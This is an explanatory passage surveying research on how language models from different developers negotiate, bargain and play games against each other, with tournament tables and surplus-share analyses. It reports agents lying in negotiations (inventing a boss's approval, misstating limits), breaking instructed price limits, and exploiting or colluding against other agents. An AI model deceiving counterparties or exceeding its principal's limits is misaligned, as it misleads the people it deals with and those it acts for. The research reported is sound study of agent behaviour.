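# How language models from different developers behave when they argue or negotiate with each other

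## What changes when two models come from different developers

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Its developer is the company that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A model becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal and a way to pursue it, such as sending offers, setting prices or placing orders. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for.

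Perplexity's shopping assistant already makes purchases, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes emerging marketplaces where agents negotiate for both buyers and sellers. Each side chooses its model independently, so a tenant's agent running on a Google model may have to agree on a rent with a landlord's agent running on an Anthropic model. Over roughly the past three years, researchers have put models from different developers into the same negotiations, markets, debates and simulated crises, and recorded which models gave way, which held out and which lost money.

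### Where a model's bargaining habits come from

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it public and available to every developer. In the later stages, together called post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, people or other models score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores reflect the developer's idea of good conduct, which some developers also write down in a "constitution" or "model specification".

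In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) sent twelve models from four developers more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. One example was a request for a board presentation promising a 50% saving with no caveats. The models' answers diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases. For most values, their preferences differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models prioritized ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini prioritized emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok prioritized efficiency. The pattern was more mixed for "business effectiveness", the value closest to bargaining.

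*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) gives direct evidence that later training changes how hard a model insists when it bargains. At first, explicit rejections made up only 0–3% of the actions of the small models it covers. After further training on negotiation, the same models rejected offers more often, explained the conflict, proposed an alternative, and used phrases like "final offer" while staying courteous.

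Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 standard games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer's identity explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than model size, reasoning ability or generation did. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and pure competition. Cooperative models were not necessarily softer negotiators. When different models bargained with each other, their average demands fell between 32% and 51% of the amount at stake, regardless of their cooperation rates.

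Some of these habits come from pretraining rather than post-training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the tendency to cooperate inside Meta's Llama-3-8B and found it stronger before instruction tuning than after, though that result is for one small model.

### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, every side of an interaction runs the same model, while in cross-play the sides run different models, which may or may not come from different developers. Self-play is easy to arrange, but it only shows how a model behaves with a partner that has the same habits. If a model tends to compromise, so does its copy, and the two appear to cooperate smoothly. Against a model that never compromises, the same model gives away most of what is at stake.

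A model can perform very differently against other models than against itself. *SocialGym* (2026) includes Werewolf, a game where a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them. As the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of games against other models and 37% against itself. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5-mini is also good at catching werewolves. The other models in the comparison with self-play are older, so part of the gap probably comes from differences in capability rather than in developer.

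Five behaviours matter most when the sides differ.

- Deference is changing one's answer towards another's position because the other holds it, not because of a better argument. A model that has correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital switches to Sydney after its partner has repeated "Sydney" twice without a reason.
- Escalation is answering a rival's move with a more hostile or more costly one. A shop's agent sees a rival undercut it by ten cents and drops its own price below cost.
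- Convergence is positions, answers or prices growing more alike over an interaction, for whatever reason. In oversight by debate, where two models argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can reach the right verdict, both debaters might drift to the same middle position and leave the judge nothing to decide between.
- Collusion is sellers holding prices above the competitive level, tacitly if they never communicate and explicitly if they agree in messages. Two agents that would each charge 1.20 dollars under competition write to each other and settle on 2 dollars.
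- Exploitation is one agent gaining systematically from another's predictable weakness. A buyer's agent learns that a seller always splits the difference between the last two offers, and so opens every negotiation with an absurdly low bid.

Researchers can rarely tell from an outcome alone how the agents behaved. Two agents may give the same answer because one deferred to the other or because one had better evidence, and two shops may charge the same price because they colluded or because they competed. To find out, researchers usually have to examine the messages and the order of moves.

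### Reservation price and surplus share

Concessions are easiest to measure in price negotiations. Suppose the seller's reservation price, the least it will accept, is 40 dollars, and the buyer's, the most it will pay, is 60. Any price between those leaves both better off than no deal, and the 20-dollar difference is the surplus they divide. At a price of 47, the buyer gains 13 dollars and the seller 7, or 65% and 35% of the surplus. The buyer's share is its reservation price minus the agreed price, divided by the surplus.

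At 63 dollars, the buyer would pay 3 dollars over the limit and would have done better to make no deal. Papers call a loss-making deal like this "individually irrational". Each side normally knows only its own limit, so neither can work out its share during the talks.

When a negotiation covers several issues, both sides can increase the total surplus by conceding on the issues that matter less to them. For example, a job candidate who cares most about salary can concede on the start date, while an employer who cares most about the start date can concede on salary. In these negotiations, researchers record both the total surplus and how the two sides divided it.

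### Separating the developer from everything else

Suppose a Claude agent buys from a GPT agent and takes 60% of the surplus. The developers' training might explain the result, but the models may also come from different capability tiers, such as a flagship and a small model. One model may be newer, buyers may have the easier role, or the prompt may happen to suit one model better.

Affonso's figures show how easily differences between model tiers and versions can be mistaken for differences between developers. The two small Claude Haiku models cooperated 39–40% of the time, and the larger Claude models 69–72%. OpenAI's reported fall from 50.3% to 1.5% compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which are in different tiers, and the rate was back up to 48.4% for the larger GPT-5.4. Comparing GPT-4o Mini with a Haiku model would suggest that OpenAI trains the more cooperative models, but Claude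 Opus 4.6 cooperated 48 times as often as GPT-5 Nano.

The idea of a developer's "strategic fingerprint", which comes from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), has a similar problem. The fingerprint was real, but it belonged to particular model versions and did not last. Payne and Alloui-Cros entered models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma alongside classic hand-written strategies, and found Gemini ruthless, OpenAI's models too trusting and Claude quick to forgive. Their more advanced OpenAI and Gemini models were GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Affonso's cooperation rates for those two also show the OpenAI model cooperating more, at 50.3% against 28.5%. For their successors, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the order reversed, with rates of 6.3% and 56.8%.

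Good experimental design removes some of the confusion. If every model meets every other, one unusual opponent can't determine how a model is judged. The price tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) covered all 25 buyer–seller pairings of five models over the same 600 products. Swapping roles shows how much the role itself affects the result. Identical prompts rule out the more obvious kinds of favouritism, though one wording can still suit one model better than another. Repeated runs matter because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Payne and Alloui-Cros matched their prompts to the last token but ran each tournament only once. The winners of each phase had more copies in the next, so an early fluke could have affected every later phase.

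A small calculation shows what swapping roles buys. Model A takes 60% of the surplus as buyer against model B, and 45% as seller against B. Start from an even split of 50, and let *r* be the value of the buyer's role and *m* the value of being A. If the effects simply add up, then:

50 + *r* + *m* = 60
50 − *r* + *m* = 45

Adding the two lines gives *m* = 2.5, so being A is worth 2.5 points. Subtracting them gives *r* = 7.5, so the buyer's role is worth 7.5 points. An experimenter who ran only the first arrangement would have attributed all 10 points to being A.

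This holds only if the effects of role and model add up. A might be an especially good buyer and an ordinary seller, and two numbers are not enough to show that. Self-play can test the assumption. If the effects add up, the buyer should take 57.5% both when A faces A and when B faces B. If the buyer takes 65% in one case and 50% in the other, the value of the role depends on the model, and a single figure for "being A" means little.

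Cross-play experiments of this kind go back to early 2024. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere negotiate a rental agreement, with each model playing both sides and both starting positions. On a single contested issue, Claude 2 reached agreement 88% of the time with itself but only 55% of the time with other models. In the deals they closed on such issues, GPT-4 took 46% of the payoff and the weaker GPT-3.5 took 61%. Claude 2 kept its private notes within the word limit 8% of the time in self-play and 37% in cross-play. Davidson and colleagues thought this showed models influencing each other's behaviour, but the cross-play score may simply pool both sides, since averaging Claude 2's self-play rate with those of its opponents gives about 39%. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*,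 Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built a platform called NegotiationArena and ran 60 negotiations in each scenario for every ordered pair among GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. When GPT-4 played Claude 2.1 in a resource-swapping game, GPT-4 won 76% of decided games when it moved second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it moved second. By the arithmetic above, moving second was worth 24 points and being GPT-4 was worth 2. In a price game with limits of 40 and 60, GPT-4 as buyer paid 41 on average, which gave it 95% of the surplus, yet all four models did about equally well as sellers. Telling GPT-4 to fake desperation raised its payoff by about 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

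*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to 13 newer models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In each of three scenarios, every model faced every other model six times in each role, and the researchers balanced who spoke first. Their statistical model adds together the difference in skill between the two sides, a term for role and a term for speaking order, then converts the sum into an expected share of the surplus. A sum of zero means an even split. When a homeowner and a contractor negotiated a single price, the role term was 0.477, and GPT-5's skill lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.460. Either one alone would raise a side's expected share from 50% to about 61 or 62%, so having the better role helped about as much as switching from Google's model to OpenAI's.

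In Zhu and colleagues' ranking of models as negotiators, models from the same developer could place far apart. GPT-5 came first overall, while o4-mini-high, also from OpenAI, came twelfth. Rank also depended on the type of negotiation. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in talks over several issues but eleventh in talks over price alone. The order changed again when each agent was given a private step for tracking the other side's offers and another for planning. In the multi-issue talks, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 then rose from twelfth to seventh and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to fourth, although the scores near the top were too close to separate with confidence.

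Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiating a job offer together captured only 80% of the available surplus, against 87% for pairs of trained business-school students. Yet Opus 4.5 took 59% of the surplus on average in multi-issue talks with other models. These results are compatible. Self-play can show how much surplus a model's habits create or waste, but not what share it would get against a different model, because a model bargaining with its own copy always averages exactly half.

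## A price-bargaining tournament among five models

Dirk Bergemann, an economist at Yale, and four colleagues reported the price tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* in April 2026. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. The 25 pairings, which included each model against itself, produced 15,000 negotiations over 600 products from Craigslist listings and Amazon price histories. For 400 products, the most the buyer would pay was above the seller's minimum price. For the other 200 it was below, so no price could suit both sides and the right outcome was no deal. The models did not know which kind of product they were negotiating over.

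All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The standings are therefore out of date, but the software logged every offer, so the results also show how each model won or lost.

### One negotiation, step by step

Each agent starts with a description of the product, its own reservation price and a rule against any deal beyond that price. It also gets advice to open aggressively, use precise numbers, make smaller and smaller concessions, and leave if no good deal is available. A fixed set of commands lets it make an offer at a stated price, accept or reject the offer on the table, send a text message, look up the product's past prices, wait or quit. An agent can use three commands per turn, after reasoning that its opponent never sees, and the talks end after ten rounds at most.

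Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this with the sale of a used laptop. The buyer will pay up to $1,200 and the seller will accept no less than $900.

1. The seller offers the laptop at 1,400.
2. The buyer sends a message complaining that this is too much for a used laptop, and separately offers 950.
3. The seller writes that it can't go that low but can give a discount, and offers 1,150.
4. The buyer offers 1,050.
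5. The seller accepts. Each side gains 150 dollars, half of the 300-dollar surplus.

In an ordinary chat, someone has to decide whether "I might manage 1,000" is an offer, a hint or a bluff. Here only the offers are binding, so the buyer could not accept that sentence without an actual offer at 1,000. Software can therefore work out each side's profit without interpreting the conversation, and the same record would allow automatic checks on deals.

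An agent that tends to compromise can easily make a bad deal on the 200 products where no price falls within both sides' limits. Suppose the seller's minimum is 80 dollars and the buyer's maximum is 70. A price of 75 looks fair, but each side loses 5 dollars. At 65 the buyer gains 5 and the seller loses 15, and at 85 these results are reversed. Their combined loss is 10 dollars at any price, so they should find out that their limits don't overlap and stop negotiating.

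### Who took the surplus

This table covers the 400 products for which a profitable deal existed. The surplus shares are averages over completed deals with all five opponents.

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
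| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% |

Sellers took about 63% of the surplus overall, probably because they named the first price. The next table gives the buyer's share in each pairing, and the seller took the rest.

| Buyer | o3 selling | Gemini Pro selling | GPT-4.1 selling | DeepSeek-V3 selling | Gemini Flash selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
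| o3 | 32.3% | 33.4% | 55.5% | 61.8% | 53.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 28.8% | 36.6% | 49.9% | 58.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6% | 23.4% | 38.9% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5% | 26.5% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 11.6% | 16.8% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 29.8% |

Averaged over both roles, o3 took 52% against Gemini Pro and 68% against GPT-4.1, which is also from OpenAI. Gemini Pro took 67% against Gemini Flash, which is also from Google. The gaps between models from the same developer were much larger than the gap between the two developers' top models.

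The effects of role and model were not additive. The buyer's share was 48.5% when DeepSeek-V3 faced itself and 29.8% when Gemini Flash did. The opponent also matters for newer flagship models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro as a buyer took about half of the surplus from a copy of itself but 66.7% from other developers' models.

Weak buyers got their smallest share of the surplus when they had little to spend. Gemini Flash took 17% in the fifth of cases with the lowest buyer limits and 30% in the fifth with the highest. The share for o3 stayed between 44% and 50% across all five groups.

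### High openings and quick concessions

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its reservation price on average, while the other four models opened at around twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any of them. Bergemann and colleagues measure a seller's concession in each round as a share of the distance between its current offer and its reservation price. On average, o3 gave up 55% of that distance per round, and the other sellers gave up between 43% and 54%.

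If the reservation price is $100 and these rates stay constant, o3's first three asking prices are $304, $192 and $141. DeepSeek-V3, which opened at 1.97 times its reservation price and gave up 50% per round, asks $197, then about $149, then $124. After conceding $112, o3 is still asking for roughly DeepSeek-V3's opening price.

A high opening price can help the seller by acting as an anchor, shifting the other side's idea of a reasonable price, as psychologists have found with human negotiators. It also gives the seller room to discover how much each buyer will pay. Economists call charging different buyers different prices "price discrimination", and o3 did it very effectively, taking 68% of the surplus against its own copy and 88% against Gemini Flash. The second figure reflects exploitation, since Gemini Flash conceded quickly to every opponent.

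o3's high opening let it concede generously afterwards and still finish with a good price. Gemini Pro opened at an ordinary 2.06 times its reservation price and conceded more slowly than any other seller. This earned it 73% of the surplus, but it also closed the fewest deals.

Gemini Flash's trouble as a buyer began after its opening bid, which was 37% below the seller's asking price. That was about as low as o3's opening bid and lower than GPT-4.1's or DeepSeek-V3's. In each later round, Gemini Flash closed 67% of the remaining gap between its bid and its limit, while o3 closed 47%. With a limit of 100 and an opening bid of 60, Gemini Flash would bid 87 and then 96, while o3 would bid 79 and then 89.

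Gemini Flash's quick concession as a buyer also went with the lowest deal rate, for less obvious reasons. Its negotiations in that role were the shortest in the tournament, at 5.7 rounds, and Bergemann and colleagues link its missed deals to walking away. A buyer that has already bid 96 has almost nothing left to offer, so it may quit while the seller is still lowering its price. Harsh sellers don't seem to explain the missed deals, since Gemini Flash closed 91.5% of possible deals with o3, which took the most from it, and only 83.3% with DeepSeek-V3, which took the least. The pattern also appears only when Gemini Flash buys. As a seller, it conceded almost as fast as o3 and closed 95% of deals.

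These results don't prove that high openings cause success, because there were only five models and they differ in much besides how they open. All five were also given the same advice to anchor and pace their concessions, so the tournament measures how well they followed it rather than what they would do unprompted. A proper test would make one model open at several levels and change nothing else.

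A training experiment in the same paper comes closest to such a test. Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models from Alibaba on transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. When the larger model, with 14 billion parameters, sold to GPT-4.1, training raised its share of the surplus in completed deals from 39% to 58% but cut its deal rate from 97% to 49%. Multiplying the two figures gives its share of all the available surplus, which fell from about 38% to about 28%. Holding out for more does not by itself reproduce o3's results.

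### Sales at a loss

When a profitable deal existed, every model broke its own limit in less than 1% of negotiations. When none existed, losses were still rare, but most were against o3. With o3 buying, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations, Gemini Flash in 9.5%, Gemini Pro in 3.5% and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.5%, while a second copy of o3 never did. As the buyer, o3 made only one loss-making deal across the five pairings. In the example where the buyer's limit is 70 and the seller's is 80, o3 was getting sellers to agree to something like 65, where only the seller loses, rather than 75, where both lose.

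Sellers accepted losses more often than buyers did, which Bergemann and colleagues see as a general weakness in the seller's role. Counts calculated from the percentages suggest that sellers were weak mainly when selling to o3, which was the buyer in 50 of the 55 sales made at a loss. Those 50 included every loss-making sale by GPT-4.1, Gemini Flash or Gemini Pro.

They suggest that o3's aggressive anchoring put weaker opponents under pressure, but that doesn't fit very well either. o3 opened so high only as a seller. When it was the buyer, its first bid was 39% below the asking price, close to Gemini Pro's 40%, and nobody sold to Gemini Pro at a loss. The sellers that gave in to o3 also weren't simply the weak ones. DeepSeek-V3 took the smallest share of the surplus as a seller, yet it held its limit against o3 in 199 of 200 cases. The explanation may lie in what o3 wrote in its messages,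 which measures of prices and rounds don't capture.

The Qwen models show how training can lead a model to accept losses. After training them to imitate the transcripts, Bergemann and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 as the opponent. A profitable deal earned a reward that grew with the model's share of the surplus. Walking away and accepting a loss both earned zero on this part of the score, so the reward strongly encouraged closing deals but did little to discourage losses. Before training, the smaller Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 4% of the cases where no profitable deal existed. Imitating the transcripts cut that rate to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 4%. Against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, the rate ended at 6.5%. The larger Qwen model's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

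### Buying cars, gadgets and houses by chat

Shenzhe Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargain over cars, electronics and homes. (Chris Zhu of *PieArena* is a different researcher.) Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. Budgets ranged from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale, and at the lowest budget no profitable deal was possible.

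The models bargained without making formal offers. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each exchange and decided what price was being proposed and whether the buyer had accepted it, so some of the apparent mistakes could be GPT-4o's.

Agents broke their limits more often here than in the tournament. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget at a rate of 11.8% and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9%. The rates were 6.3% and 5.8% for GPT-3.5, and 0.5% and 0.9% for DeepSeek-V3. o3 went over budget at a rate of 2.7%, though it almost never broke its limit in the tournament. The instructions probably account for part of the difference. The tournament's prompt required agents to check every deal against the limit step by step, while the prompt here only told the buyer to accept nothing over budget.

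Zhu, Sun and colleagues also estimated how much money people lose when a weaker model bargains for them. They compared 39 sales that seven pairings of models had all completed, using DeepSeek-R1 against itself as the baseline. Buyers represented by GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more. When those models sold to DeepSeek-R1, the price was 6.9% to 14.1% lower. They call this a loss of profit, but they measured the drop in average price, so profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. If a seller's cost is 80 dollars and the price drops from 100 to 86, its profit falls from 20 dollars to 6. The average price in these sales was about 1.4 million dollars, so the figures mostly reflect house sales.

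When one side was always GPT-3.5, the average discount depended more on the seller's model than on the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's moved it by at most 2.6. This imbalance may come from the set-up, since it did not appear in the tournament, where the best and worst buyers were 23 points apart and the best and worst sellers were 27 points apart.

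Sellers asked buyers early on how much they could spend, and many buyers told them, despite an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary. Sellers then aimed for that figure even when it was above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided overpaying like this. But across all the models, buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller than that of buyers with small budgets.

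o3 again got the best prices overall, both buying and selling, but this time its deal rate as a seller was below average at every budget level. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 earned more in total. o3 may have closed fewer deals because the buyer made the first offer in these negotiations, or because the prompt gave no detailed advice on anchoring.

### Lies, sums and instructions

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues also recorded how often each model lied, whether it calculated its own payoff correctly, and whether it reported the final terms in the required format. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each took about 50% of the surplus and closed 93% or 94% of their negotiations. But GPT-5.2 calculated its payoff correctly every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 80% of cases and Grok 3 in only 15%. GPT-5.2 and Grok 3 always used the right format, compared with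 62% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often added explanations to otherwise correct terms. These are harmless to a human reader but could stop a marketplace's software from recording the deal.

Models that are worse at arithmetic seem to accept worse deals. The four models that accepted terms worse than walking away in more than 1% of cases (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) were also the four worst at calculating their payoffs. In Bergemann's tournament, o3 drew GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash into losses more often than any other sellers. Calculating a payoff there took only one subtraction, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

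A separate language model counted the lies by comparing each message with the sender's private instructions. Lies included inventing a boss's approval and misstating one's own limit, though many human negotiators would regard the latter as ordinary bluffing. GPT-5.2 told 34 lies per 100 messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 32 and Grok 3 told 16. Zhu, Cui and colleagues checked the model's judgments against those of other models and human readers, but acknowledge that some bias may remain.

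The rate of lying is one of the few measures on which a developer's models are similar. All four xAI models lied less often than any of the nine others, with rates from 6 to 18 per 100 messages. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, at 40. The type of negotiation also mattered. OpenAI's o4-mini-high told 6 lies per 100 messages in talks over several issues and 47 when only the price was at stake, and Grok 3 went from 8 to 35, above GPT-5's 29. When price is the only issue, negotiators mostly argue from costs, deadlines and rival quotes that the other side can't check.

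Agents gained very little by lying. In talks over several issues, an agent that told ten more lies per 100 messages than its opponent took about 0.3 percentage points more of the surplus. A worse reputation went with a larger gain. A judge model also scored each agent from 0 to 100 on whether one would want to do business with it again, and an agent that scored ten points below its opponent took about 2.3 percentage points more of the surplus.

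All three sets of experiments use one-off deals, so an agent that opens at three times its cost or talks a rival into a loss never has to deal with that rival again. With repeat customers, the same behavior might lose more money than it makes. But a model can have both a good reputation and a large share. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 had the largest average share of any model, 58%, and the second-highest reputation score.

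## Supply contracts between OpenAI, Google and Alibaba models

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu of the University of Connecticut gave their agents a harder problem than the five-model tournament, where only the price was negotiable and a deal was worth as much in round ten as in round one. Liang and Xu's seller and buyer had to agree on both a quantity and a total payment, each round of delay reduced their profits, and the buyer knew something about demand that the seller did not.

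The seller makes each unit for $30, and the buyer resells it to consumers for $60. A buyer with strong demand expects to sell about 80 units and a buyer with weak demand about 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The seller initially treats the two types of buyer as equally likely. The buyer's profit is its expected revenue minus the payment, and the seller's profit is the payment minus $30 per unit.

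An extra unit costs $30 to make and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order is therefore 80 units when demand is strong and 40 when it is weak. These orders create surpluses of about $2,160 and $960, which the payment divides.

Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a middle-tier model and an older, lowest-tier model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Of their 9,840 negotiations, 7,920 paired a model with itself, 480 paired two different OpenAI models, and 1,440 paired models from different developers. The prompts included the rules, the profit formulas and the odds, but not the best strategy.

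### What rational players would do

Each side has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its profit once for every round after the first. At a discount factor of 0.9, a surplus of 100 is worth 90 if the sides agree in round two and 81 if they agree in round three. At 0.4, it is worth 16 in round three. A side with a high discount factor is patient because it loses little profit by waiting. The main experiments used factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and both agents had access to both factors.

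Liang and Xu compared the models with a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, a prediction of how rational players behave when one of them has private information. At every point in the game, each player makes its best move given the other's strategy and its own beliefs about what it can't see. Each player updates those beliefs from the other's moves by the rules of probability.

Here, a buyer with strong demand wants to pass for one with weak demand, so that the seller thinks less money is at stake and asks for less. A rational seller expects this bluff, so a buyer whose demand really is weak may order slightly fewer than 40 units to prove it. This works because a buyer with strong demand would lose too much by ordering so few.

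Rational players finish in 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, a strong-demand buyer accepts, while a weak-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two.

Patience decides how they divide the surplus. The economist Ariel Rubinstein solved a simpler version in 1982, in which both sides know how much is at stake, and *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the formula. Whoever makes an offer needs to leave the other side only what it could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later. Let *x* be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, *y* the seller's share when the seller proposes, and *b* and *s* the buyer's and seller's discount factors. Then:

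*x* = 1 − *sy*
*y* = 1 − *bx*

Substituting the second line into the first gives *x* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *bs*). If both factors are 0.9, a buyer who proposes gets 53%. If the buyer's factor falls to 0.4 and the seller's stays at 0.9, the buyer gets 16%. Private information changes the figures only a little. The full benchmark, averaged over who opens, gives an impatient buyer 13% against a patient seller and a patient buyer 91% against an impatient seller.

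### Good deals that took too long

In the main self-play experiment, the models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice the predicted 1.25. After discounting, only 66.2% of the possible surplus was left, compared with 96.4% for rational players.

Flagship models captured more of the surplus than lowest-tier models (98.9% compared with 91.0%), but they took longer to reach a deal (an average of 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75). When the surplus was discounted for delay, a lowest-tier model could do better than a flagship. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, took 3.75 rounds, and discounting reduced the surplus it captured from 98.7% to 50.8%. Google's lowest-tier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3% after discounting.

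How realistic these losses are depends on how long a round takes. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. The losses would be more realistic if a manager had to approve every offer, because a round might then take days.

Almost all loss-making deals occurred in the lowest tier, where they made up 19.2% of deals, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none among the flagships. Within the lowest tier, the rate was 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only one of the three that reasons before answering, but it also belongs to a later generation, so its reasoning may not be the cause of its lower rate.

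Agents that accepted losses, which the prompt prohibited, had usually miscalculated. One buyer facing weak demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and noted privately that this left a small profit, but its expected revenue was only $2,161. Buyers made 109 of the 138 errors, probably because they had to estimate uncertain sales while sellers only had to multiply the quantity by 30.

### How each model splits the surplus with itself

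This table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus in self-play, before discounting.

| Developer | Flagship | Middle tier | Lowest tier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 37.9% | GPT-5-mini: 41.9% | GPT-4o-mini: 39.8% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 53.9% | Gemini 3 Flash: 51.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 44.3% | 50% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91.4% | Qwen3-32B: 66.8% | Qwen2.5-14B: 52.7% | 70% |

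The developers rank in the same order in every tier, which suggests that each has its own bargaining profile, although Alibaba's three models span 39 points, more than the 30-point gap between Alibaba's average and OpenAI's. Because each model negotiates against a copy of itself, it is also unclear whether Qwen3-Max takes 91% as a buyer because it buys well or because it sells badly.

### The six pairings between developers

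Only the three flagship models negotiated with models from other developers. Each row of this table covers 240 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. The shares and profits are averages before discounting.

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | $845 | $711 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | $691 | $843 | 2.79 |
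| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | $918 | $616 | 4.13 |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 66.4% | $972 | $467 | 2.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | 61.2% | $957 | $587 | 4.70 |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini 3 Pro | 79.0% | $1,158 | $315 | 2.35 |

Averaged over both roles, Gemini 3 Pro took 56% against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max. GPT-5.2 took 54% against Qwen3-Max.

Gemini 3 Pro won its match-ups against both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. Liang and Xu attribute this to its aggressive first offers, which claimed 82–92% of the surplus. When two copies of Gemini negotiated, their demands canceled out and they split the surplus almost evenly. GPT-5.2 tended to reason about fair splits, and Qwen3-Max as a seller mostly added a margin to its costs, so neither matched Gemini's demands.

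Across the six pairings and the flagships' self-play games, Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller. With GPT-5.2 selling, Qwen3-Max took 59%, Gemini 54% and a second GPT-5.2 38%. With Gemini selling, Qwen3-Max took 61%, a second Gemini 54% and GPT-5.2 43%. But Qwen3-Max was by far the worst seller, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini sold about equally well. Gemini had the highest average as a cross-play buyer, 66.7%, only because it bought from Qwen3-Max.

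A model's split with itself therefore depends on the difference between its buying and selling skills, while its results against others depend on their sum. Gemini is good at both, so its skills cancel in self-play and add up against everyone else. Simple scores can express this. The buyer's share is roughly 61, plus the buyer's buying score, minus the seller's selling score:

- GPT-5.2 scores −12 for buying and +10 for selling.
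- Gemini 3 Pro scores +2 for buying and +8 for selling.
- Qwen3-Max scores +10 for buying and −18 for selling.

When Gemini buys from Qwen3-Max, the formula gives 61 + 2 + 18 = 81%, and the actual figure was 79%. The formula comes within three points of all nine results. These flagships' strengths seem to have stayed much the same from one opponent to the next, although Liang and Xu call bargaining power "relational, not intrinsic". Nine results are only a modest test of a formula with this many adjustable scores.

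### Developer or capability?

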